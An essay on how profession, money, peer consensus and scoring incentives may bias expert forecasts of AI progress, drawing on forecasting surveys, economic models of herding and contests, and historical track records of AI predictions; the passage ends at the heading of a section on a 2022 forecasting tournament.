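# Bias in Expert Forecasts of AI Progress and How Groups Revise Their Views

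## What AI forecasts are and how bias in them can be detected

Forecasts of AI progress are estimates of when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability. The most contested ones concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or beats people at most cognitive work. Well-informed people disagree by decades about when it will arrive. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years when he spoke to a reporter in October 2026, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. His co-founder Shane Legg later raised his probability of AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65%, as Inc. Russia reported. In spring 2026, the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecast AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100.

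People who disagree about AI timelines (forecasts of when AI will reach a given capability) accuse each other of bias, meaning error that leans in one direction across many forecasts. Those with late timelines say that company heads have a reason to forecast early because they need to persuade investors. Those with early timelines suspect that academics and economists are clinging to habits they formed when progress was slow.

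Part of the gap comes from different definitions. By AGI, Hassabis means a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain. LEAP's question, as described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), is about a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists forecast the year in which more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. A laboratory could therefore have a system that meets Hassabis's definition for some time before one that meets LEAP's is on sale.

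*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, traces much of the apparent disagreement to such differences in definition. Language models drafted most of the text and the researchers checked it. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because one is forecasting when a capability will first exist and the other when it will affect jobs. But definitions do not explain all of the disagreement. People with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions, and bias is a possible explanation.

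### Who makes the forecasts

AI researchers mostly give their forecasts in large surveys. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2023 survey in which the median forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The wording of such questions affects the answers considerably. Company leaders and staff forecast in interviews and essays, often without giving a probability. Superforecasters are people selected for their excellent records in past forecasting tournaments, usually on geopolitics and economics. They are practiced at judging probabilities but usually have no special knowledge of AI. Economists tend to forecast output and employment.

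Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus pool predictions from anyone who takes part. Sarma and colleagues report that its community forecast for AGI was about 2033 in early 2026, using less demanding criteria than many definitions. Specialist groups also build their own models. The best known of these groups is probably the AI Futures Project, a small organisation behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They use the term to mean roughly the point at which a company would rather lose its human researchers than its automated ones.

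LEAP is useful for studying bias because several of these kinds of people answer the same questions. Its panel has more than 300 experts (computer scientists, industry staff, economists, policy researchers), about 60 superforecasters and a sample of the general public, who answer a new set of questions roughly every month. In spring 2026 the superforecasters' median year for AGI was 2047, close to the experts' 2050. The institute also asks the same people some questions again, which shows how they revise their forecasts.

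### What stands behind a single date

A date like 2050 is one point on a probability distribution, which spreads a forecaster's belief over all the years in which an event might happen. The median answers from LEAP experts were an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does arrive by then, a 25% chance of arrival by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Each figure is the median of a separate set of answers, so no single expert need hold all these views. Someone who did would have an overall chance for each year equal to 80% of the conditional figure, which gives 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Her overall chance would reach 50% when the conditional figure reached 62.5%, in about 2057 if we draw a straight line between the stated points. A newspaper could quote her accurately and still make her look either sceptical or worried, depending on which figure it chose.

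Researchers judge such probabilities by their calibration, meaning how closely they match the frequency of the events. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about seventy should occur. Nobody can run this check on AGI, which will arrive once or not at all, so researchers test forecasters on nearer-term questions and hope that the skill carries over. Sarma and colleagues caution that Metaculus's strong calibration record on well-specified short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy about an unprecedented event.

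The usual measure of accuracy for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 90% scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and a forecast of 60% scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. If it does not happen, the same forecasts score 0.81 and 0.36.

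The squaring has a purpose. If someone believes that the probability is *q* but states *p*, her expected score works out as

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²,

and the last term vanishes only when *p* equals *q*. A person who privately thinks 60% expects to pay 0.24 if she says so and 0.33 if she says 90% to get attention. A rule with this property is a proper scoring rule: stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. Interviews and conference talks have no such rule.

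In 2025 the most confident quarter of LEAP's experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040. The least confident quarter gave 30% or less. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, published a proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, prepared with the company's model Claude. Inc. Russia reports that the proof has passed the main independent technical checks, but the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, has not accepted it. If the question resolves as "yes", a forecast of 81% will receive a penalty of 0.04 and a forecast of 30% will receive 0.49, though a forecaster can be unlucky on a single question.

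### Bias and noise

Suppose a milestone arrives in 2030, and two groups of five people had forecast its date. The first group said 2022, 2026, 2030, 2034 and 2038, and the second said 2033, 2034, 2035, 2036 and 2037. The average miss is similar, at 4.8 years for the first group and 5 for the second. The first group's errors cancel, so its average forecast is exactly right and its problem is noise, meaning scatter with no direction. The second group's forecasts are closer together, but their average is five years late. The first group's mean squared error is 32, all of it from scatter. The second group's is 27, of which 25 comes from the shared lean toward later dates (five years, squared) and only 2 from scatter.

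So the biased group has the smaller squared error here, and it would seem more trustworthy to an onlooker because its members agree. Asking more people like them would not help, because averaging their forecasts removes noise but not bias.

A single milestone cannot show that the second group is biased, which matters for everything said about AI forecasts since 2025. If an unforeseeable breakthrough brought the date forward by five years, careful, unbiased forecasters would have missed in the same direction. Evidence of bias requires many outcomes that do not all depend on the same chance event.

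### Profession, money and peers

Professional identity, meaning the assumptions and loyalties that come with a line of work, may bias forecasts. If it does, people from different professions should give different dates for the same precisely defined event even after seeing the same evidence. The direction of the bias is not obvious. A machine-learning researcher may overrate her field because she has devoted her career to it, or she may resist the idea that a larger model will solve problems she has worked on for twenty years without success. Economists know that factories were slow to adopt electric power, and they may expect AI to spread slowly too, whether from sound judgment or from habit.

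If financial stakes bias forecasts, staff with shares should forecast differently from equally informed people without them, and the difference should change when the stake does. The bias could run in either direction, though the usual charge is that money makes AI seem near. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in autumn 2026. A company in that position gains if buyers expect its products to do most office work soon. Yet in those same months Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling on the industry to slow down, which is hard to read as a simple sales pitch. A firm that fears regulation has reason to describe the danger as remote, and so does a researcher whose grant supports a rival approach to AI. A charity that raises money to fight AI risk has reason to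 describe the danger as near.

Peer consensus, by contrast, should make forecasts within a group cluster more tightly than the evidence warrants and shift when a respected member speaks, even if there is no news. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the nonprofits that worry most about AI catastrophe as a small world, and mentions that two of its most prominent forecasters, Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano, are married to each other. Peer pressure in that group presumably favours early dates, while in a university department where colleagues laugh at talk of superintelligence it would favour late ones.

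### Why a correlation does not settle it

Suppose a survey finds that AI company staff give earlier dates for AGI than outsiders do. This shows that people's forecasts are correlated with where they work, but not why. People who already expected AGI soon may have sought out the companies (selection), or working there may have changed their views, through colleagues or through owning shares (influence). The staff may also know more than outsiders.

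An episode in 2026 makes this last possibility hard to dismiss. Anthropic let researchers from Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, work inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they interviewed staff and saw data on training and computing power, as well as results from unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. They attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI. Outsiders could not have seen all of this evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic had previously published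 an estimate of 1.7 times, and METR got 1.9 using data from newer models.

The finding led people to revise their views. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median for the Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027, Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Mowshowitz thinks they should have revised their views months earlier, because the companies' staff had been saying as much all along and, in his view, should have been believed.

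People with no stake in Anthropic came to agree with its staff after seeing what they see, but this is weaker evidence for the influence of private information than it appears. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, so Lifland and everyone else had to update largely on METR's judgement. Critics cited by Mother Jones point to METR's dependence on the company's cooperation. The evaluators also spent eleven weeks hearing the opinions of the company's researchers, which may have influenced their own.

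Insiders' impressions also differ from inside data. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a company by the same amount. Inside data can also support later dates. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI to argue that the systems manage much shorter tasks in real research work than benchmark trends imply. He finds that the length of task that AI completes with 80% success at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the *AI 2027* scenario projected. He could make little use of Anthropic's data because the company had not published any in comparable detail.

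Researchers could separate the explanations by comparing the same people before and after they change position with similar people who stay put, and scoring everyone on the same questions. In a hypothetical example, company staff have a median forecast of 2030 and comparable outsiders 2045. If the staff's median was already 2032 in the year before they were hired, and the outsiders' forecasts have not changed, selection accounts for thirteen of the fifteen years. The other two years reflect a change after hiring, which could come from better information or from influence. Better information should improve accuracy on near-term questions that the inside data bear on, whereas influence alone would shift the dates without improving accuracy, and might reduce it. Researchers could also show the inside data to randomly chosen outsiders and see whether their forecasts move as far as the staff's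 did. Tracking people who leave or sell their shares provides a further check, but an imperfect one, since a view picked up at work may outlast the job.

Even a proven motive does not show that a forecast is wrong. Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. His admission is a good reason to look for other evidence about the date, but is not itself evidence about it. When the writer Benjamin Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, many readers accused him of believing chief executives' hype. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that company leaders had predicted progress only slightly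 too early and nearly everyone else too late. He estimates that developments the leaders had expected in six months took six to 18. Todd was judging his own forecasts along with the others, and the results from a single 18-month period could be due to luck. Still, his review gives an estimate of how much to adjust the leaders' forecasts, whereas someone who knows only that a chief executive owns shares cannot tell whether to add six months or twenty years.

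## How incentives can distort a forecast: the formal models

Economists have built formal models of which way a given reward should push a forecast. Most of these models describe people who predict economic growth or company earnings, and assume that they handle probability correctly, so any distortion comes from what the forecaster stands to gain. The models mostly leave out forecasters like the chief executive who talks up AI to sell shares. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, set such "partisan" forecasters aside to study people who only want to look able or win a prize, and find that even these modest motives are enough to distort a forecast.

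To compare the models, suppose that the public evidence points to AGI in 2040, and that one forecaster also has private evidence, perhaps an unpublished experiment, that points to 2030. If the two are equally reliable, her honest estimate is 2035.

### Copying to protect a reputation

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argued that managers imitate each other's investments, even when they have good private information against them, because they worry about what the labour market thinks of their ability. In the model, two people decide one after the other. Either may be able or not, and neither knows which. Able people tend to receive similar evidence because it reflects the same truth, while the others receive noise. Observers see both decisions and later the outcome, and then revise their opinion of each person's ability.

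Some invented numbers show why this leads to copying. Ana and then Ben must say in public whether AI will pass a certain test next year, and the public evidence makes it an even bet. Each has a 50% chance of being able. Able forecasters all see the same evidence, which is right 80% of the time, and the others see something no better than a coin toss. If observers assume that both are honest, they should give Ben these chances of being able:

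| | Ben was right | Ben was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ben agreed with Ana | 65% | 46% |
| Ben disagreed with Ana | 53% | 13% |

Ben does better by agreeing, whatever the outcome, because a disagreement means that at least one of the two is not able, while two able people can make the same mistake through bad luck.

Suppose Ana has said yes and Ben's evidence points to no. The two pieces of evidence cancel out, so he thinks both outcomes are equally likely. If he speaks honestly, he can expect observers to give him a 33% chance of being able, the average of 53% and 13%. If he copies Ana, he can expect about 56%, or 50% if observers know he would have copied her whatever his evidence, because they then learn nothing about him. Both are better for him than 33%, so he copies her and nobody learns what his evidence was.

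Scharfstein and Stein thought that this result required the evidence seen by able people to be correlated. Ottaviani and Sørensen, in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that it does not, except in degenerate cases. Even without that correlation, Ben wants observers to believe that his evidence pointed to the forecast most likely to prove correct, and once Ana has spoken, that is often her forecast.

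In their 2006 paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen remove Ana, so their forecaster has nobody to copy, but she still moves towards the public evidence. If she honestly forecasts 2035, observers who take her at her word can work out that her private evidence pointed to 2030. She expects the true date to be around 2035, so that evidence will probably look five years too early. She would prefer observers to think it had pointed to 2035, and they will if she announces 2037.5. In general, if an honest forecaster gives her private evidence a weight of *k* = τ/(τ + ν), where τ and ν are the precision (one divided by the variance) of the private and the public evidence, this forecaster gives it *k*².

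This trick works only on naive observers. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that if observers know what she is doing, no stable arrangement exists in which her forecast reveals everything she knows. In one stable arrangement, forecasters say only "early" or "late". If both the public and the private evidence have a standard deviation of ten years, the two words correspond to about 2034 and 2046. A forecaster whose evidence points to 2030 then gives the same forecast as one whose evidence points to 2039. Her forecasts are not biased in either direction, but her wish to look like a good forecaster makes them vaguer than they need to be.

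A forecaster's incentive to stay close to the consensus also depends on her not knowing how good she is. Able forecasters have better private evidence, so their honest forecasts differ more from the consensus, and one who is confident of her ability can signal it by exaggerating the difference. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite Owen Lamont's finding that older forecasters deviate more from the consensus, which fits this account if people learn about their own ability with time. By the same reasoning, a doctoral student in machine learning might stay close to the dates her field usually predicts for AI milestones, while a famous professor might exaggerate how much he disagrees with them. Both would give honest forecasts to an employer who committed in advance to judging them only by the size of their errors.

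### Exaggerating to win a contest

The most accurate forecaster gets a disproportionate share of public attention, according to the handbook chapter *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, so coming first brings much larger rewards than coming second. *The Wall Street Journal*, for instance, typically wrote up the winner of its half-yearly forecasting survey.

Ottaviani and Sørensen model a contest in which a very large number of people submit forecasts at the same time and the closest forecast wins, with the prize split among everyone who gave it. A forecaster's expected prize from naming a date is the probability that the date is right, given her evidence, divided by the density of rivals who would also have named it if it were right. The forecaster in our example thinks 2035 is the most likely date. Naming a slightly earlier date barely lowers her chance of being right, because probability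 is nearly flat around its peak. But it reduces the number of rivals who would share the prize, because the public evidence keeps most forecasts near 2040 and fewer people name dates further away. She therefore raises her expected prize by naming a date earlier than 2035.

If all her rivals were honest, her best choice would be to ignore the public evidence altogether and say 2030. Once everyone exaggerates, though, the rivals are more spread out and she has less to gain by moving away from them. The contest settles where the weight *C* that each person gives to private evidence satisfies

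(1 − *C*)τ = *C*²ν.

With equally reliable evidence, this gives *C* ≈ 0.618 instead of the honest 0.5, so she forecasts 2033.8. A reader who knew about the contest and the quality of her evidence could correct for the exaggeration and work out what she really thinks, but newspaper readers will rarely know either.

Forecasters may disagree in public even when they have no private evidence. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) assumes that all forecasters share the same information and know the true probabilities. In the model, some customers follow accuracy closely over time, while occasional customers go to whoever did best in the last period. An earlier version with the same title, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (Bennett, Geoum and Laster), describes these incentives as wages that depend on both accuracy and the publicity that a correct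 forecast brings to the employer.

The forecasters in this model spread out until their forecasts resemble the true distribution of outcomes. If everyone knows that the chance of a recession is one in ten, about a tenth of the forecasters who work purely for publicity will predict one. If too few did, the reward for being right would more than justify the risk, and someone would switch. Published dates for AGI could in principle vary widely for the same reason, even among people who privately agree.

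Laster and his co-authors tested the idea on twenty years of growth forecasts from *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*, a survey of American forecasters. The average forecast was more accurate than virtually every individual forecaster, yet many forecasters regularly departed from it by a substantial amount. As the model implies, those whose pay depended most on publicity departed furthest. But firms that depend on publicity may simply hire bolder people, so the evidence does not show that publicity changed anyone's forecasts.

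A more direct test is to examine the errors. An honest forecaster uses everything she knows, so on average her forecast does not predict the direction of her error. If she exaggerates, her forecasts above the consensus tend to be too high and those below it too low. If she shades her forecasts towards the consensus, the pattern reverses. Tightly clustered forecasts are not enough to show shading, because honest forecasts also vary less than outcomes do.

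Ottaviani and Sørensen report that most such studies find exaggeration, and they consider the evidence clear for stock analysts' earnings forecasts. The economists Keane and Runkle, whom they cite, were less convinced because the same surprises tend to cause errors in all of a survey's forecasts.

It is also unclear whether exaggeration is deliberate. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2017) found that individual professional forecasters typically over-react to their own news, while the consensus under-reacts. They attribute the individual over-reaction to a psychological tendency to give too much weight to outcomes that recent news has made more likely. A forecaster who does this sincerely will make the same errors as one who exaggerates to win a prize, and will keep making them when there is no prize.

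### Following others for good reasons

People can also copy each other without caring about reputation or prizes. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who choose in turn between two options and want only to choose correctly. Each has a piece of private evidence and sees what everyone before them chose, but not why.

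Suppose each person's evidence is right two times in three, the options start out equally likely, and anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced goes with her own. Ana and Ben choose first. The chance that the evidence misleads both of them is 1/3 × 1/3, or one in nine. When it does, Carla sees both choose the wrong option. Each choice implies odds of 2 to 1 in favour of that option, so together they imply 4 to 1. If Carla's own evidence points the other way, it halves the odds to 2 to 1, still in favour of the wrong option, so she follows Ana and Ben.

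Dan, who is next, knows that Carla would have made the same choice whatever her evidence was, so he learns nothing from it. He is in the same position she was, and he follows too, as does everyone after him. In an information cascade like this, people stop adding what they know to what the group knows, so a thousand people may end up agreeing based on two people's evidence.

If Ana and Ben disagree, their choices cancel out and the process starts again with Carla and Dan. The queue eventually settles on the wrong option one time in five. Bikhchandani and his co-authors have undecided people toss a coin instead, which makes the chance of a wrong cascade two in nine after two people and two in seven in the long run.

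Either figure is better than the one-in-three chance of being wrong that each person would face alone, so copying is rational. But the group wastes nearly all its evidence. If 101 people wrote down what their own evidence suggested before seeing anyone else's answer, the majority would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

A cascade can look just like reputational copying, but Hirshleifer and Teoh's review, *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets* (2001), separates the two because they have different causes. Carla believes what she says in public, whereas Ben, when he was protecting his reputation, did not think Ana's answer was any more likely than the alternative. An anonymous survey could distinguish the two if people are franker when nobody can identify them. Some doubt that they are. Ottaviani and Sørensen report that a study of the anonymous Survey of Professional Forecasters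 concluded that its members face incentives similar to those in surveys with names attached.

Cascades are also easy to break, because everyone in them knows how little evidence they rest on. In the example, one public report as reliable as a single person's evidence would be enough for the next person to rely on her own evidence again. Bikhchandani and colleagues use this to explain why mass behaviour can change suddenly after minor news. If AI forecasts were in a cascade and forecasters suddenly shifted their dates together after a modest result, that would not mean the result was important.

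The model applies less well to people who publish probabilities. Suppose the question is whether an AI system will reach some milestone by 2030. If Ana's evidence favors yes, she states 67%. Ben then states 80% if his evidence also favors yes, and 50% if it favors no. Carla can work out from these numbers which answer each person's evidence favored. If Ana's and Ben's evidence both favored yes but Carla's favors no, she states 67%, and Dan can work out what her evidence favored too. No cascade begins, so the group keeps learning. Cascades are more of a danger when people hear only that someone has "short timelines" or "long timelines", as they often do on social media.

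People in the model also know exactly which evidence each person has seen, but real forecasters do not. For instance, anyone who treated METR and Eli Lifland as independent sources on Anthropic's progress would have counted some of the same evidence twice, because Lifland had relied on METR. The model's rational agents would not make this mistake, so confidence in a real group may grow even faster than the theory implies. Still, following others is often right. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024) review three decades of this research in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* and note that learning from others can pool information efficiently but can also block it completely.

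### Preferring to be right soon

A proper scoring rule is meant to give forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability they actually believe. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, show that it can fail to do so when an event might happen at any time before a deadline and the forecaster values earlier rewards more. If the question is whether a volcano will erupt by 2030, an eruption settles it at once, but a "no" can't be confirmed until 2030. The forecaster therefore cares most about her score in the cases where the volcano erupts early, and she can improve that score by stating a higher probability than she believes.

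The derivation is short. Let E[X] be the probability that she privately gives the event, and *P* the probability that it happens early. A score that arrives early matters 1 + *r* times as much to her as one that arrives at the deadline, where *r* is her discount rate for the period. Under the Brier score, her expected penalty for stating a probability *G* is

(1 − E[X])·*G*² + (E[X] + *P*·*r*)·(1 − *G*)².

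The first term covers the cases in which the event does not happen. The second covers those in which it does, with extra weight on the early ones. The penalty is smallest where the derivative with respect to *G* is zero, that is, where

(1 − E[X])·*G* = (E[X] + *P*·*r*)·(1 − *G*),

which gives

*G* = (E[X] + *P*·*r*) / (1 + *P*·*r*).

If she believes the event has a 50% chance, with a 20% chance of happening early (*P* = 0.2), and her discount rate is 0.5 (*r* = 0.5), then *P*·*r* = 0.1 and she states 0.6/1.1, or 54.5%. If *r* or *P* is 0, she states what she believes. If only a "no" can arrive early, she states too low a probability instead.

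Hoga and Lehmann prove a similar result for forecasts of a date, using a standard score for whole probability distributions. The impatient forecaster moves her entire distribution earlier. Suppose she thinks a breakthrough is certain within twenty years and equally likely at any moment until then, so her honest median is ten years away. With a discount rate of 5% a year, she would report a median of about 7.6 years under their formula.

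To test whether real forecasters behave this way, Hoga and Lehmann used data from Metaculus, which awards reputation points under a proper scoring rule as soon as a question is settled. They sorted yes-or-no questions by hand and compared 775 that had fixed resolution dates, such as questions about who would win an election, with 798 that could resolve early but only as "yes". They included only the 202 forecasters who made enough predictions of both kinds.

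These forecasters were close to perfectly calibrated on the fixed-date questions, where events they gave a 25% probability happened 23.2% of the time. On questions that could resolve early, such events happened only 17.1% of the time.

The two sets of questions also differ in topic. Elections accounted for about 25% of the predictions on fixed-date questions and 3% of the others, which were more often about technology, geopolitics and disease. Hoga and Lehmann reweighted the data so that the topics matched, and they compared each forecaster's predictions across the two sets, in case different people were drawn to different questions. The gap remained after each adjustment, and also when they kept only each person's first or last forecast on a question.

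They estimate that for events that happen 30% of the time, the average forecaster says 32.9% if the date is fixed and 36.4% if the event can come early. For events that happen 70% of the time, the average forecast is about 70% if the date is fixed and 79% if the event can come early. These estimates come from a straight-line fit that fails at the top of the scale, where it gives a forecast of 100.4% for events that happen 90% of the time, so the larger gaps are less certain than the smaller ones.

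It is harder to establish that impatience causes the bias. People might overestimate how often things happen, without thinking about their points. Hoga and Lehmann's main reply is that the bias reverses, as their theory requires, on 197 questions that could only resolve early as "no", where forecasts tended to be too low. They find it implausible that a cognitive bias would depend on which way round a question is put. But the reversal is less clear-cut than the main result, and most of these questions are about sports tournaments, where the event that can happen early is a team's elimination. Someone who expects too much to happen too soon would overestimate the chance of eliminations as well as of wars and product launches, so the check does not rule out this explanation.

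The size of the effect is also a reason for doubt. The formula holds for both the Brier score and the logarithmic score that Metaculus uses. To turn a belief of 70% into a forecast of 79%, a forecaster would need a discount rate of about 60% over the life of the question, even if the event was sure to happen early if it happened at all. Yet half of the forecasts in the data covered less than four months. At a more ordinary rate of 10%, the same belief would become a forecast of 72% at most. Hoga and Lehmann argue that the incentive is stronger than it appears in the data, because people also like to be honest. It seems more likely that impatience explains some of the gap and that forecasters also simply misjudge how fast things happen. An experiment that randomly assigned people to immediate or delayed payment could separate the two causes.

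Their results also provide little direct evidence about AI. Only 2% of the predictions on fixed-date questions and 3% of those on other questions concerned AI, and most long-range questions are missing because nobody knows the answers yet. Hoga and Lehmann expect the bias to grow with the horizon, which would make it largest for questions such as when AGI will arrive. An informal version of the incentive exists for these questions. A commentator who predicts AGI by 2030 could be celebrated as a visionary next year, while one who says it will not come before 2050 has to wait until then for full credit.

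Their preferred remedy is to ask whether something will have happened by a particular date and to give no reward before then, even if the answer is already known. A platform can withhold its points until that date, but it can't stop journalists and colleagues from rewarding forecasters sooner.

### Which way the incentives pull

Reputation tends to pull forecasts towards the consensus, and contests push them away from it. Neither consistently makes forecasts earlier or later. If the forecaster in the first example had private evidence for 2050 rather than 2030, her honest estimate would be 2045, but she would say 2046.2 in a contest. So competition for attention could make AGI forecasts too late as easily as too early, depending on where the consensus lies and who has evidence against it.

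Time preference is the only one of the four models that predicts a bias towards early dates for an event like AGI, but most of the forecasters in Todd's review gave dates that were too late. The model could still be right because, as Hoga and Lehmann acknowledge, impatience may partly offset an opposite bias. If impatience did affect those forecasts, however, it was not the strongest influence on them.

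Most people who forecast AI face several of these incentives at once. A researcher at a think tank may want the respect of colleagues with late timelines, television invitations and some visible success before her grant runs out. The models can't be used to determine which of these will affect her forecasts most. To find the direction of her bias, someone would have to compare many of her past forecasts with what happened.

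## How past forecasts of AI and other subjects scored

The psychologist Philip Tetlock made the best-known comparison of this kind in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Starting in the mid-1980s, he recruited 284 people who earned their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics, and collected about 82,000 probability estimates from them over nearly two decades. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a country's growth rate staying in its recent range, rising above it or falling below it. The experts answered questions about their own specialities and about subjects they knew only from the news.

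Overall, the experts were about as accurate as someone who gave each outcome a one-in-three chance. Events they had called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time, and more than a quarter of the events they had called certain didn't happen. Specialists were barely more accurate in their own field than well-read outsiders, though both easily beat a sample of Berkeley undergraduates. Simple rules, such as predicting that the recent rate of change would continue, did better than the experts, and formal statistical models did better still.

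A doctorate, long experience or access to classified information made little difference to accuracy, while style of reasoning mattered more. Tetlock used a questionnaire to place the experts on a scale between two types from an essay by Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" explain most things through one big idea, while "foxes" combine many smaller ideas and are more willing to doubt them. Foxes were better calibrated. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions in their own field, perhaps because they knew enough to build a case for whatever their theory predicted. Experts whom journalists often consulted were also less accurate than their lesser-known colleagues. This fits the contest models, in which bold forecasts attract more attention, but journalists may prefer hedgehogs because they make livelier guests.

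Experts defended some of their forecasts by objecting to the scoring. An analyst might overstate the risk of a war on purpose, because missing a war is worse than raising a false alarm. Another might have faced harder questions than his colleagues, or have predicted something that very nearly happened. Tetlock rescored the forecasts to allow for each of these defences. Some of the adjustments narrowed the gap between foxes and hedgehogs, but it was hard to eliminate.

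The economist Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock had left out questions any specialist would find too easy. Caplan argued that experts would have comfortably beaten laypeople on them. If he is right, Tetlock's results show that experts do poorly on questions they dispute, but are weak evidence about expertise in general. The results would still count against expert forecasts of AI timelines, because experts strongly disagree about them.

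Results from later tournaments were more encouraging. Starting in 2011, IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, paid several teams to compete at forecasting world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, which recruited thousands of volunteers and each year named the top 2% superforecasters. Most of them stayed near the top the following year, so their success was not just luck. Mellers and her colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

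So some people are skilled at forecasting, and researchers can identify them. But most of the questions closed within a year, while Tetlock's most discouraging results were for forecasts several years ahead. Hadshar warns in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines* that there is limited evidence that superforecasters keep their advantage on technical subjects like AI, over long periods, or for unprecedented events.

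### Sixty years of predicted dates for AI

Nobody ran a forecasting tournament on AI in the field's early decades, so researchers have to collect old forecasts from books, articles and interviews. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 257 such predictions made since 1950. They could extract a single year for the arrival of human-level AI from 95 of them.

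More than a third of those dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction. In 1965, for example, Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Experts and non-experts gave much the same spread of dates, and recent predictions looked much like the old ones that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala concluded there was little reason to trust the experts' dates more than anyone else's.

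The cluster of forecasts at around 20 years away looks like a sign of bias, since a date that far off is close enough to be exciting but too distant for the forecaster to be proved wrong soon. It could also come from honest ignorance. Suppose someone thinks human-level AI depends on a breakthrough that has a 3.4% chance of happening each year. Her median forecast is 20 years away, and it will still be 20 years away after a decade without the breakthrough. The lack of a breakthrough would take a long time to become strong evidence against her estimate. Even if she were right about the 3.4%, there would be a 12% chance of no breakthrough in the 62 years from 1950 to 2012.

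Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes–Garreau law", a half-serious claim that people predict wonderful technologies will arrive just before the end of their own lives. They compared each predicted date with the year in which the forecaster could expect to die. The dates were spread widely before and after the expected deaths, rather than clustered shortly before them as the law implies. Many forecasters did expect to live to see human-level AI, but that alone doesn't show bias, because a 45-year-old who predicts it in twenty years will usually expect to be alive then, whatever her motives.

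The collection has serious limits as evidence about bias. People who thought AI was a century away had little reason to publish a date, so the sample probably leans towards early ones. The predictors also meant different things by human-level AI, and many wrote so vaguely that Armstrong and Sotala had to judge which year they meant. They could count a prediction as wrong only if its date had passed by 2012, which excludes most of those made in the preceding twenty years. The predictors had also read each other's work, so the 95 dates may represent far fewer independent opinions.

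Forecasts of narrower achievements are easier to check. In a 2016 survey, 352 AI researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 specific milestones, including writing a high-school essay and folding laundry. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed their answers six years later, after the release of ChatGPT, and judged that the estimates had been neither too early nor too late overall.

### The 2022 tournament

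The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, is a stricter test because its participants gave probabilities on precisely worded questions. By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions, and it published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.
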